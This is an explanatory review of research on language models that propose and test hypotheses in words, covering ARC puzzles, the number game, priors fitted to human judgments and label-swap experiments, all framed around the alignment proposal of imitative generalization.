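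Hypotheses in words also helped on some other problems. Compared with writing programs directly, using them raised accuracy from 61% to 73% on one-dimensional versions of ARC puzzles, and from 59% to 69% on rules for transforming lists of numbers. They made no difference on string-editing tasks of the kind that spreadsheet software automates, because GPT-4 already solved 94% of those without them.

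### Rules that the model can't follow

GPT-4 solved 19 puzzles when it had to apply a hypothesis itself, without a program, and it did no better with the human-written descriptions. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, by Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), looks more closely at this gap between finding a rule and following it.

In their system, GPT-4 proposes up to five rules, and a symbolic interpreter, a program that carries out rules mechanically, applies each one to the examples. If a rule is in ordinary English, GPT-4 first translates it into Python. The system keeps the rule that gets the most examples right and shows GPT-4 the examples that rule got wrong, and GPT-4 revises it. This continues for up to three rounds in all. Suppose the first two examples fit the rule "pick the smallest number in the list", but the output in the third isn't the smallest number. GPT-4 may then change the rule to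 "pick the first number in the list", which fits all three.

The researchers counted how often a method got every new example of a task right, which is unlikely to happen without the correct rule.

| Type of task | Direct answers | Model checks its own work | Loop with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out which objects set off a machine | 28% | 32% | 59% |
| Translating commands made of invented words | 0% | 0% | 85% |
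| Transforming lists of numbers | 40% | 52% | 61% |
| ARC-like puzzles on 5-by-5 grids | 14% | 9% | 15% |

The interpreter helped a lot on the first two types of task, less on lists, and hardly at all on the small grids. When each grid example was scored separately, direct answers got 33% and the loop got 19%.

Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4, instead of the interpreter, apply the rules the loop had found. On the invented commands, the share of tasks solved entirely correctly fell from over 80% with the interpreter to almost zero with GPT-4, although GPT-4 had written the rules. The researchers acknowledge that nobody should expect a language model to match an interpreter on such recursive rules, but they had not expected so large a gap.

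This result matters for the networks that stand in for people during the search in imitative generalization. If a network can't follow a correct rule that a person could follow, the rule gets a low score and the search discards it. The result isn't an objection to the proposal itself, because there people apply the rule.

Another concern is that GPT-4 tended to add an exception when a rule failed, and seldom started afresh. In one list task, its first rule was to remove the number 2, which it then changed to removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise 2. The revised rule may fit more of the examples, but few people would believe it. A human prior would count against such a rule, but the loop doesn't penalize it because it ranks rules only by how many examples they get right. On the invented commands, the loop did better with one proposal per round (95%) than with five (85%). Qiu and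 colleagues suspect that picking the best of five sometimes favored a rule that fit the examples too closely.

People described the rules differently from GPT-4. In one grid puzzle, a yellow object falls, and any row it completes disappears. GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions on the number in each cell and the numbers next to it. One person wrote "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it", which is easy to understand for anyone who has played Tetris. It is also much easier to judge whether this rule is plausible than whether GPT-4's list is.

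Two further tests were closer to real data. When the new lists were longer than the examples, accuracy fell less with rules than with direct answers. But any large D will contain some wrong labels, and a single wrong example among eight made GPT-4 substantially worse at finding the rule, even when the prompt warned it that some examples might be wrong. Wrong examples also hurt people's performance, but less.

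### Puzzles that resist a stated rule

Stating a rule and then applying it is called induction. The alternative, transduction, goes straight from the examples to an answer for a new input. An ordinary neural network does roughly this, and its users can't read whatever rule it may have learned.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches by training one copy of an 8-billion-parameter language model to write the program behind a puzzle and another copy to write the output grid. Both copies trained on the same artificial puzzles. To make these, the researchers started with about a hundred hand-written programs that solve ARC puzzles and had language models vary and recombine them into hundreds of thousands of new ones.

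On ARC's 400 public validation puzzles, the best induction system solved 38% and the best transduction system 43%. A combined system, which used a program if one fitted all the examples and a direct prediction otherwise, solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. In an earlier comparison, most of the puzzles induction solved were ones transduction failed, and vice versa. Models retrained from different random starting points showed the same division, so it wasn't an accident of training.

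Programs did best on puzzles that required counting or combined several ideas. Direct prediction did best on judgments of appearance, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. This fits Barnes's observation that people learn to recognise dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions. But the rules here had to be written in Python. A person who reads "look at whether the shape is more upright or more flat" needs no further definition, so people given rules in English might solve some of the puzzles that the programs couldn't, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

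Using Python programs as hypotheses also means that the score in imitative generalization needs a prior to choose between programs that fit every example. For a given input, a program either produces the label in D or it doesn't, so P(y | x, z) is 1 or 0. A program that misses one example has a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and all the programs that fit every example tie at zero. Wang and colleagues had no prior and used a program that fitted. Li and colleagues picked one at random or took a majority vote.

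Wang and colleagues found only one puzzle for which a program fit all the examples but failed on the new grid, and Li and colleagues report that about 9% of the programs that fit the examples are wrong in this way. The rates are probably low in part because puzzle designers choose examples that convey a particular rule, whereas the photographs of huskies were not chosen to rule out the snow.

An exact program also gives people no labels to judge and no chance to add what they know beyond the text, although they could still read the program and rate its plausibility. This would be a serious loss in the husky example, because nobody can write a short program that recognises a big fluffy dog resembling a wolf. A short program can count white pixels in the lower half of a photograph, so a search limited to short exact programs would find that shortcut and miss the right rule.

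### From Python back to English

For a while, ARC researchers made progress by having models write more programs. In a 2024 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ryan Greenblatt described having GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and choosing among them by how well they fitted the examples. He reached 50% on the public test set. Later that year, Jeremy Berman added an evolutionary step, in which a model revises the best programs and the system tests them again. According to ARC Prize, which runs competitions on the benchmark, his method scored 53.6% with a model that scored 14% by itself.

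A harder version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025. Berman found that its rules were often too complicated to write neatly in Python, so he kept his evolutionary method but replaced the programs with plain English instructions. In the new system, which Berman describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, xAI's model Grok-4 writes 30 instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok-4 apply each one to the example grids, and an instruction earns partial credit for the share of cells it gets right. If none is perfect, Grok-4 revises the best five one at a time, then writes five more that combine the strengths of the best so far.

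The system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%, and 79.6% on the original benchmark. The gain over Berman's earlier system shows that a model can now apply English rules well enough to guide a search for better ones. GPT-4 had gained almost nothing from human-written descriptions without the help of programs. The gain doesn't show that English is better than Python, because Berman had also changed to a much stronger model. Grok-4 was still far from reliable. Berman reports that reasoning models would run for twenty minutes, describe a plainly asymmetrical object as symmetrical, and fail to recognize the error when corrected.

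### Choosing between rules that all fit

The new grid in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle often contains something that the examples don't, so several rules may fit the examples but give different answers. The right answer depends on the rule that the puzzle's author had in mind, and in ARC Prize's tests, at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. A solver therefore benefits from sharing people's sense of which rule is natural.

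*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes this choice explicitly. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produce up to 29 candidate answers with their reasoning: eight from a text version of the puzzle, ten from a picture of it and eleven from programs. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each reads all the reasoning together and picks two answers. The benchmark allows two attempts, so the system submits the two answers with the most support. It scored 72.9% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps unpublished, compared with 54.2% for the best single model on the leaderboard at the time.

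Land's analysis of a run on the public puzzles separates finding the right rule from choosing it among the candidates. At least one candidate was correct for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. The judges solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. In one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The examples did not show what should happen at the edge of the grid, so the judges used their two attempts to cover both possibilities.

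They did worse when the obvious rule was incomplete. In one puzzle, the examples show something like water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them as outliers and chose the majority's simpler rule. People know that water doesn't run through walls, so a human judge might well have kept the minority's answer. Land had also tried a judge that scored each candidate on whether its reasoning was logical, but dropped it because consistent reasoning can still rest on the wrong rule.

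The form in which a model worked on a puzzle also mattered, as it had for Li and colleagues. On a puzzle whose rule resembles looking through a magnifying lens, seven of the ten candidates produced from pictures were correct, while all eleven programs failed. Only programs solved another puzzle, which required tracing a boundary. Among the 130 grids for which the system generated every candidate, seven had a correct answer only from programs, six only from pictures and two only from text.

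Land also tried making the models state intermediate ideas before solving. In one version, a model first wrote a hint for the solver. In another, it identified the objects, then the transformation, then the answer. Both made the candidates more alike, which hurts on puzzles where the models rarely propose the correct rule. The more closely a prompt prescribed how to reason, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. Land observed these effects during development and didn't run controlled comparisons with equal amounts of computation.

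### Do explicit hypotheses still help?

Newer models soon passed these scores without an outside loop to propose and test rules. The AI company Imbue (2026), which evolves Python programs for ARC puzzles, reports that the best model on ARC-AGI-2 scored 54.2% at the start of 2026 and that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% by late February.

So there is much less reason than in 2023 to build a loop that proposes and tests hypotheses just to improve accuracy. But models may still be using explicit rules to get the newer scores. When GPT-4 answered an ARC puzzle directly, it wrote the output grid at once, so stating hypotheses gave it a chance to think first. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and can propose and reject rules along the way. None of the newer scores comes with a comparison of the same model with and without stated rules, which would show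 how much the rules contribute.

Some evidence that the rules are still there comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that a player has to figure out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets it keep notes as it plays, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in a shorthand it developed itself.

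Astra wrote that shorthand for its own use, and the benchmark scores only how well it plays, but imitative generalization needs rules that someone else can use. To test this directly, researchers could give Astra's notes to people who had never seen the game and compare their play with that of newcomers without notes.

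## Can people's prior over hypotheses be learned from their judgments?

Most systems that search for the rule behind a few examples treat every rule that fits as equally good. Cognitive scientists who want to predict which rule people will choose can't do that, because people dismiss many rules that fit. Some have therefore tried to infer people's prior from their answers. The attempt closest to imitative generalization is *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023). A language model proposes concepts in words, and a formula weights each concept by how well it fits the examples and by a prior that Ellis fitted to human data.

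### Concepts that fit 16, 8, 2 and 64

Ellis first tried this on the number game, using ratings that the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum had published in 1999. Eight participants saw example numbers between 1 and 100 and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to the same concept. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rate the other powers of two as almost certain, even numbers such as 24 as possible, and odd numbers such as 23 as extremely unlikely.

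To see what a prior contributes, suppose each example is drawn at random from the concept, with every member equally likely. If a concept has n members, including these four numbers, the probability of drawing the four is (1/n)⁴. So among concepts that contain all four, smaller ones fit better.

| Concept | Members up to 100 | Fit, relative to the powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/4,800 |
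| Powers of two from 2 up | 6 | 1 |
| Those powers except 32 | 5 | 2.07 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 5.06 |

The examples favor the powers of two over the even numbers by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, which is reasonable because four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two. But the examples also favor the same set without 32 over the full powers of two, by (6/5)⁴, or about 2.07 to 1, and they favor a bare list of the examples by even more. Nothing in the data counts against leaving out 32, so only the prior can rule that out. If these four concepts were the only candidates and had equal priors, the probability that 32 belongs would be 12%. If people find each of the last two concepts in the table 1,000 times less plausible than the powers of two, that probability rises to 99%.

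### Working backwards from ratings to a prior

Ellis's system uses Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, to propose concepts. Codex receives the example numbers and completes the phrase "The number is", typically 50 to 100 times. It also translates each concept into a short Python program that lists the concept's members. The likelihood is the one used in the table, except that it allows a small chance that an example came from anywhere between 1 and 100. A concept that excludes one example therefore fits badly but remains possible.

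The fitted prior is

Prior(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

where C is a concept in words. A small network called all-MiniLM-L6 turns the sentence into φ(C), a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and θ is a list of 384 weights. The formula multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. The total is the logarithm of the prior, apart from a constant that is the same for every concept, so it could stand in for log Prior(z) in Christiano's formula. Because similar sentences get similar numbers, the prior can also score a sentence that played no part in the fitting.

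Ellis never asked anyone how plausible a concept was. He looked for the weights that made the model's predictions agree best with people's ratings of numbers. The model's probability p that a number belongs is the share of the total weight held by concepts that contain it. If r is people's average rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the fitting chooses θ to maximize

Σ [r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

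where the sum runs over every rated number and every set of examples. People who have seen only 16, for instance, rate 64 as about 50% likely to belong. If the model starts out at 20%, the fitting moves θ toward features of concepts that contain 64, such as "square numbers", and away from features of concepts that don't, such as "numbers around 16".

A few other parameters adjust the predictions. One is the temperature, T, which raises each concept's weight to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 3 would shrink odds of 4,800 to 1 to about 17 to 1. Without something like this, the concept "even numbers" would need a very high prior to explain why people still think 24 might belong.

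For comparison, Ellis used a prior with no human data, which was the probability that the small language model CodeGen gives to the sentence. This version matched people's ratings decently, and the fitted prior matched them very closely. Writing the concepts in Python instead of English made the match significantly worse, even with a fitted prior.

The number game is a small test, though. Tenenbaum's data contain only eight sets of examples, and Ellis fitted about 400 parameters to them. He tested the model on ratings he had left out of the fitting, but these were ratings of particular numbers, so the fitting could still use people's ratings of other numbers after the same examples.

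### Rules about shapes

A second test used far more data, covering 112 rules and 1,596 participants. In each round, participants saw one to five shapes, guessed which ones an alien language calls "wudsy", and then learned the right answers. The rule could be simple ("green triangles") or depend on the other shapes present ("the largest blue object"). Ellis used the first 15 of the 25 rounds.

This task is closer to imitative generalization, because the model scores a rule by the labels it predicts for given shapes, and a rule doesn't score higher for covering fewer cases. Under this scoring, "powers of two" and "powers of two except 32" would score the same until someone asked about 32. Similarly, the hypotheses that huskies look like wolves and that husky photos have many white pixels score the same until a photo shows a husky on grass.

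With GPT-4 proposing 100 rules per round, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers. Ellis found that the fitted prior was critical here. The same rule about shapes can be worded in many ways, and CodeGen's probabilities depended heavily on the wording, whereas the fitted prior could depend on the meaning. Another model, which built rules from 28 logical building blocks and also had a fitted prior, fit people's answers slightly less well after about a billion proposals.

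The 81% comes from new participants and new shapes, but the rules were the same ones Ellis had used for fitting. So he tested two new rules, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", on 16 new participants. Using the prior he had already fitted, the model correctly predicted that people would learn the first rule after two rounds. It predicted four rounds for the second, and people needed three. Two rules are a small sample, but this is direct evidence that a prior learned from some judgments can carry over to hypotheses those judgments didn't cover.

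The model also reproduced some of people's mistakes. When the rule was that a shape must be the largest present and also blue, both people and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue one". Ellis could make the model slightly more accurate than people by fitting it to the right answers, but it then matched people's judgments less well. A psychologist would choose the version that better matches people, but someone who wants correct labels on D* might prefer the more accurate one.

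### How much does the fitted prior explain?

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, give a reason to doubt that people's prior can be learned from their judgments. They used a larger number-game dataset with 255 sets of examples and left 51 entire sets out of the fitting. They started from Tenenbaum's model, which has a fixed list of 5,084 hypotheses, such as "multiples of 6" or all the numbers in some interval. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.66. Fitting a separate prior weight for every hypothesis raised this only to 0.67.

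Fitting the likelihood as well raised it to 0.78. A neural network that first learned to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then learned from people's answers reached 0.81. After the examples 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's model favors multiples of 6. People mostly miss that pattern and seem to think of even numbers. The network's predictions suggest that they also think of numbers ending in 6, although 78 doesn't end in 6. Tenenbaum's model gives a likelihood of zero to any hypothesis that excludes an example, so it rules out "numbers ending in 6" whatever the prior.

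This doesn't refute Ellis's result, because 178 sets of examples aren't enough to determine 5,084 separate weights. Evidence from people's answers about the weight of "numbers ending in 6" doesn't change the weight of "numbers ending in 7", whereas Ellis's prior would give the two sentences similar weights. But the increase from 0.67 to 0.78 suggests that much of the mismatch was in how people connect a hypothesis to the data. If a researcher models that connection wrongly and fits only the prior, the fitted prior may be distorted to make up for the error. Imitative generalization is less prone to this problem, because it asks people separately about the prior and about how a hypothesis connects to the data.

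Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, fitted a much simpler prior to the same 255 sets. Its one parameter is the share of prior probability that goes to mathematical rules rather than intervals. The value that best fit people's judgments was 0.9, which reduced the mismatch from 0.36 with an even split to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means identical answers.

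When the model predicted from the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, the mismatch rose from 0.36 to 0.60. Removing the prior as well raised it only to 0.66. So most of the increase came from using one hypothesis, which is what imitative generalization does when it picks a single z*. People's answers in the number game appear to reflect the kind of spread of beliefs that Christiano wanted z to express.

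### Keeping several hypotheses and choosing what to test

A learner with several hypotheses can also look for evidence that tells them apart. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) modeled this with Zendo, a game in which players arrange colored blocks to discover a hidden rule. A player sees one arrangement that follows the rule, tests seven more, and then judges whether eight new ones follow it.

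The system keeps a pool of rules written in words. After each test, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit worst, and the program drops low-weight rules and copies high-weight ones. To choose the next test, the language model suggests a limited number of arrangements, and the program calculates how much each is expected to change the weights. Suppose "there is a blue block" and "all the blocks are blue" are equally likely. Testing two blue blocks would be useless because both rules predict the same result, but testing a blue block with a red one would eliminate one rule.

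People judged 5.26 of the eight arrangements correctly on average. The system scored 6.55 under the assumption that rules always hold, and 5.35 under the assumption that they hold only most of the time. The less accurate version matched people much more closely, accounting for 57% of the variation in their accuracy from rule to rule, compared with 10% for the strict version.

The prior in this system isn't fitted to anyone. It is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the number of words in the rule. Even so, the system predicted people's individual answers better than the best earlier model of the game, whose makers had fitted it to human data. (The researchers did choose noise settings that made it behave more like people, so it wasn't entirely independent of the human data.)

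Brevity works well for colored blocks, but it is a poor substitute for plausibility in the husky example. "Its lower half is white" has five words, and "a big fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" has nine, so this prior would favor the shortcut by (9/5)², or about 3 to 1.

The choice of tests also mattered. With strict rules, the system scored 6.55 when it calculated which of the suggested tests would be most informative, 5.84 when it tested random arrangements, and 4.72 when the language model picked the tests without that calculation. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. In its experiments, language models tried to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing further triples. They often proposed triples that fit their current guess, although triples that broke it would have been more likely to expose a mistake. Prompts based on techniques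 that help people counter this bias, such as trying the opposite of the last example, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% across the six models that reason before answering.

In the husky example, looking up the label of a husky on grass would be the decisive test. Imitative generalization can't use such tests, because nobody knows the labels in D*. But developers could use the same calculation to find inputs in D* on which the best-scoring texts disagree, and show people what each text implies about those inputs before they judge how plausible it is.

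*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the system to model a number game in which the order of the examples matters. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to infer "numbers around 30", and keep that rule when they then see 24, 21, 36 and 39. If the 31 comes near the end, they infer multiples of three and ignore the 31. Under Bayes' rule, the order would make no difference. The system reproduces the effect because it keeps only a limited pool of hypotheses, and shrinking the pool has much the same effect as distracting the participants. So people's conclusions depend on which hypotheses they happen to be considering as well as on their prior, and a prior fitted to those conclusions may reflect both.

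### From small puzzles to long texts

Ellis's method shows that one step of imitative generalization is possible. A modest number of human judgments can train a function to score hypotheses stated in words, and the function works on at least some new hypotheses. The work also gives a reason not to use a language model's own probabilities as the prior, though CodeGen was tiny even for 2023 and a stronger model might do better.

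Models of this general kind can also match people's judgments outside small puzzles. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a system that writes a probabilistic model for each situation it receives as text. In three experiments, its conclusions generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half.

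Getting the human data is the biggest difficulty in carrying the method over. Ellis's fitting needs people to look at examples and say what they expect of new cases. People can do this with four numbers, but not with a billion examples. If they could, a network could learn to imitate their answers directly and no text would be necessary. Developers would therefore have to fit the prior on small problems and then apply it to long texts about subjects that people don't understand, which is itself a distribution shift. A prior that has learned to score "even numbers" might give a guide to protein structure a high score for reasons unrelated to its plausibility, and its 384 numbers can hardly record whether claims on different pages contradict each other.

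Barnes's plan avoids part of this problem, because people can at least try to say which of two texts is likelier even when they couldn't label the data themselves. But none of the priors described here were fitted to such comparisons, so nobody has shown that the prior implicit in people's guesses agrees with the one they would state if asked. Guesses also can't distinguish hypotheses that agree on every case people rate. "Powers of two" and "numbers with a single 1 in binary" have the same members, so rating numbers can't show that people find the first more natural. That is harmless for these two because they never disagree, but a shortcut could match the right rule on every case people have rated and still differ from it on D*. The ratings then wouldn't show which of the two people find more plausible.

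Ratings are also a poor measure of very large differences in plausibility. If people rate 32 as 99% likely after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, then "powers of two" must be about 205 times more plausible to them than "powers of two except 32". Any larger ratio would produce a rating too close to 100% to measure. The invented husky example needed a ratio of about 3.3 million.

Showing people more examples could offset a strong prior and so reveal its size. Suppose 50 draws from the powers of two didn't include 32, and people still thought 32 as likely to belong as not. The prior ratio would then be (6/5)⁵⁰, or about 9,000. But this works only if people combine evidence as Bayes' rule requires, and the effects of order suggest that they don't.

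A fitted prior also depends on whose answers went into it. In another experiment, Lake and colleagues fitted their network to the answers of younger and older adults who were learning to sort shapes into two categories. After the first round of practice, rules based on a single feature best described 17% of the network's behavior when it imitated the younger group and 5% when it imitated the older one. The older group may have learned more slowly rather than started with a different prior, but the fitting doesn't separate the two.

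Expertise would matter even more for a text about protein folding, where most people's first impressions are of little use. A prior fitted to quick, unaided guesses also wouldn't reflect the help that Christiano hoped AI assistants could give people in judging such texts.

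## Do a model's proposals follow the data or its own expectations?

Ellis had to fit a prior to people's answers, but a language model already has expectations from its training. If the model gives the same account of what makes a hotel review sound genuine before and after reading thirty reviews, the account is evidence about its training and only weak evidence about the reviews.

### Taking the examples away

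Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, tested this by having models write hypotheses with and without labelled examples. The five tasks were to identify unhealthy comments in online conversations, funny Reddit posts, genuine hotel reviews, chest X-rays that show pneumonia, and picture questions that lead GPT-4o to misreport whether an object is present. Each task has two equally common classes, so random guessing is right half the time. Every prompt named the task, and half also contained labelled examples, usually 30.

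The researchers compared three ways of writing hypotheses. Plain prompting asks the model once for five hypotheses. In each of three rounds, iterative refinement measures each hypothesis's accuracy on separate labelled data, shows the model the ranking and asks for better ones. HypoGeniC writes new hypotheses from the examples that the current ones get wrong. GPT-4o then labelled test cases by checking whether each one matched a hypothesis. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over the five tasks.

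| Method | Best hypothesis, without examples | Best hypothesis, with examples | Average hypothesis, without examples | Average hypothesis, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 68.62% | 68.56% | 62.12% | 62.72% |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38% | 70.20% | 66.76% | 66.68% |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66% | 67.18% | 63.76% | 63.04% |

The examples made almost no difference, and the same was true for two other models under plain prompting. The best hypotheses from Qwen2-VL averaged 65.0% without examples and 63.8% with them. Those from Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 64.4% without examples and 64.1% with them on the four tasks it didn't refuse.

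The hypotheses were often nearly identical. With or without examples, GPT-4o wrote that truthful hotel reviews mention both good and bad aspects of the stay. On the X-rays, it named different signs of pneumonia in the two conditions, but a radiology textbook would list both.

Labelled data was still useful for choosing among hypotheses, though much less useful for writing them. Iterative refinement had the highest scores, and even in its "without examples" version the model saw how accurate each hypothesis was. The best of five hypotheses also beat the average by several points, though some of that gap is luck, since the highest of five noisy scores would exceed their average even if the hypotheses were equally good. This doesn't rule out imitative generalization, where D enters through the score and the proposer need not see it, but the search can only choose a text that the proposer has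 written.

A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4o was also the executor, and the prompt asked it whether a comment was unhealthy, so it could often answer correctly whatever the hypothesis said. The published tables don't include its accuracy without a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4o only had to say whether a case fitted the stated pattern, without being told what the pattern was for. The averages were again close, at 66.9% without examples and 66.0% with them, but examples raised the best score on X-rays from 75.6% to 80.8% and lowered it on the picture questions from 63.1% to 57.5%. The researchers give no measure of spread for these figures, so either change could be noise.

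### Swapping the labels

Liu and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that the prompt presented healthy comments as unhealthy and the reverse. GPT-4o's hypotheses then averaged 60.0%, compared with 62.7% with correct labels. If GPT-4o had described what the mislabelled examples had in common and labelled the test cases by that description, the average would have been about 37%. When the prompt listed each example next to its label, instead of grouping the examples by class, the average was 61.9% with swapped labels and 62.8% with correct ones.

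Some of this resilience probably comes from the executor, which could give sensible labels despite a bad hypothesis. A smaller test avoids that problem. The researchers showed a model six texts presented as examples of positive sentiment, though up to five were negative, and asked it for a hypothesis and the examples that supported it. When five were negative, the model usually cited only the positive one.

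A person might well do the same and conclude that somebody had mixed up the labels. A strong prior protects against bad data. GPT-4 may have had only a weak one in the list puzzles of Qiu and colleagues, which would explain why a single wrong example hurt its performance so much. But a strong prior would also make a model resist correct labels when its expectations were wrong.

Hotel reviews were a partial exception. Swapping the labels changed nearly half of GPT-4o's predictions when it used several hypotheses at once, and lowered the best single hypothesis's score by about 4.5 points. This may be because the model's expectations about fake reviews are weak. The hypotheses it proposed without seeing examples scored 57.0% on average, the lowest of the five tasks. But when the prompt put each example next to its label, the swap did not lower the best hypothesis's score, so the layout of the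 prompt mattered too.

### What people made of the two kinds of hypothesis

Nine people compared pairs of hypotheses for the comments, the jokes and the hotel reviews, and could answer that the difference was hard to tell. One hypothesis in each pair came from a prompt with examples and the other from a prompt without. Overall, people slightly preferred the hypotheses written without examples, though the margin varied between tasks. A language model that rated the hypotheses from 1 to 5 also scored those written without examples slightly higher for helpfulness (4.01 against 3.95) and novelty (2.67 against 2.45).

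The raters saw only a few examples from each class, so they must have relied mostly on how sensible a hypothesis sounded. People make a similar judgment when they estimate Prior(z) in imitative generalization. The result suggests that people find a model's unaided guesses quite plausible. It also means that their approval is not evidence that a hypothesis came from the data.

We can learn little about the data from seeing a model propose a familiar hypothesis. Suppose a model is asked to explain a dataset D, and it often claims that genuine reviews mix praise and complaint. It makes this claim in 95% of runs when D supports it and in 90% of runs when D doesn't. If we started out thinking the claim as likely as not, seeing it in the model's output should raise our confidence to only about 51%. We would have to score the claim on D to learn more.

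### Reading off a prior by repeated guessing

A model's expectations must be measured before they can be compared with people's. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) measured them with a method that psychologists had already used on people. In one test, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a new prediction for a man of that age. They ran 100 chains of these predictions, each 12 rounds long. As a chain goes on, the starting age matters less, and the predictions come to reflect the expectations about lifespans that GPT-4 started with.

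The method rests on a property of Bayes' rule. Let h be a hypothesis (here a lifespan) and d the data (the man's age). Suppose a learner draws h from its posterior p(h | d), and the program then draws new data from p(d | h). If the hypotheses in a large set of chains already follow the prior p(h), the next round leaves their distribution unchanged, because

Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. Chains that start elsewhere move towards this distribution.

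For example, suppose there are two kinds of coin. Kind A lands heads 80% of the time and kind B 20%, and the learner's prior is 90% for A. We flip a coin of kind B once and show the learner the result. It then picks a kind at random, using its posterior probabilities. We flip a coin of the kind it picked and repeat the process, with the learner starting from the same prior each time. The chance that the learner picks A is 75% after the first flip, 87% after the second and 90% after the third. It stays at 90%, which is the learner's prior, so we can find the prior without asking the learner for it.

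Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's responses with earlier results from people in three areas. When people and GPT-4 estimate how often a coin lands heads, the estimates of both drift towards a coin that almost always lands the same way. Their priors about how strongly a cause produces its effect also looked alike, as did their most common predictions for six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film running times and cake baking times. The researchers made these comparisons by eye, because the human data existed only as published graphs.

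The exception was the reigns of the Pharaohs. People overestimate how long Pharaohs ruled because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. This helps someone who wants accurate labels, but it also means the model's prior differs here from the human one.

The method assumes that GPT-4 samples its answers from a posterior. In the coin example, a learner that always picked the likelier kind would pick A after both heads and tails, and the chains would suggest a prior of 100% for A. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) develops a way to tell whether a model samples or always picks the likeliest answer. As a partial check, Zhu and Griffiths used the priors they had recovered to predict further judgments by GPT-4 about causes. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, barely above the 0.85 for a prior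 that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for that same prior.

### A free human prior, or a replacement for the data?

On a hopeful reading of these results, a model trained on human writing may have absorbed roughly what people expect, so its proposals would already lean towards texts that people find plausible. Developers would then start with much of the human prior and need far fewer human judgments than if they had to learn it from scratch. Zhu and Griffiths similarly suggest that psychologists could use a model's prior as a first guess at people's.

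The other reading is that the model's expectations replace both the data and human judgment. The proposer writes what it already expected, an executor with the same expectations labels the cases sensibly regardless of the text, and a third model with the same training rates the text plausible. The three would agree, but their agreement would hardly depend on D. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o was both proposer and executor.

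Both readings can be right for different tasks. The hopeful one fits subjects that people have written about at length and are mostly right about, such as rude comments, the symptoms of a common disease or what a husky looks like. On these subjects a person could have supplied the hypothesis too, so little is lost if the model didn't get it from the data.

The other reading fits tasks where D contains something that few people have written down. A small example is that the "subjective" sentences in SUBJ come from film reviews. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues discovered this, but its prompt never mentioned subjectivity. If the prompt had named the label, as the prompts of Liu and colleagues did, the model could have offered a standard definition of subjective writing instead. Christiano and Barnes are most concerned with cases of this kind.

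The score can correct a wrong expectation only if the right hypothesis is among the candidates. If a model writes that hypothesis once in a hundred attempts, 60 attempts will miss it 55% of the time. If the model writes it once in ten thousand attempts, 60 attempts will almost certainly miss it. People judging plausibility can't correct this, because they see only the hypotheses the model proposes.

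### Looking for evidence against a guess

If a model's first idea is wrong, the model needs evidence that contradicts it. Jhaveri and colleagues used a rule-guessing game to measure how well language models look for such evidence, and found that the models tended to test cases that fitted their current guess. Each game begins with three numbers that satisfy a hidden rule and at least three other reasonable rules, so the model can't be sure from them which rule is the hidden one. The model then alternates for 45 rounds between stating a guess and proposing another triple, and learns whether each triple satisfies the rule.

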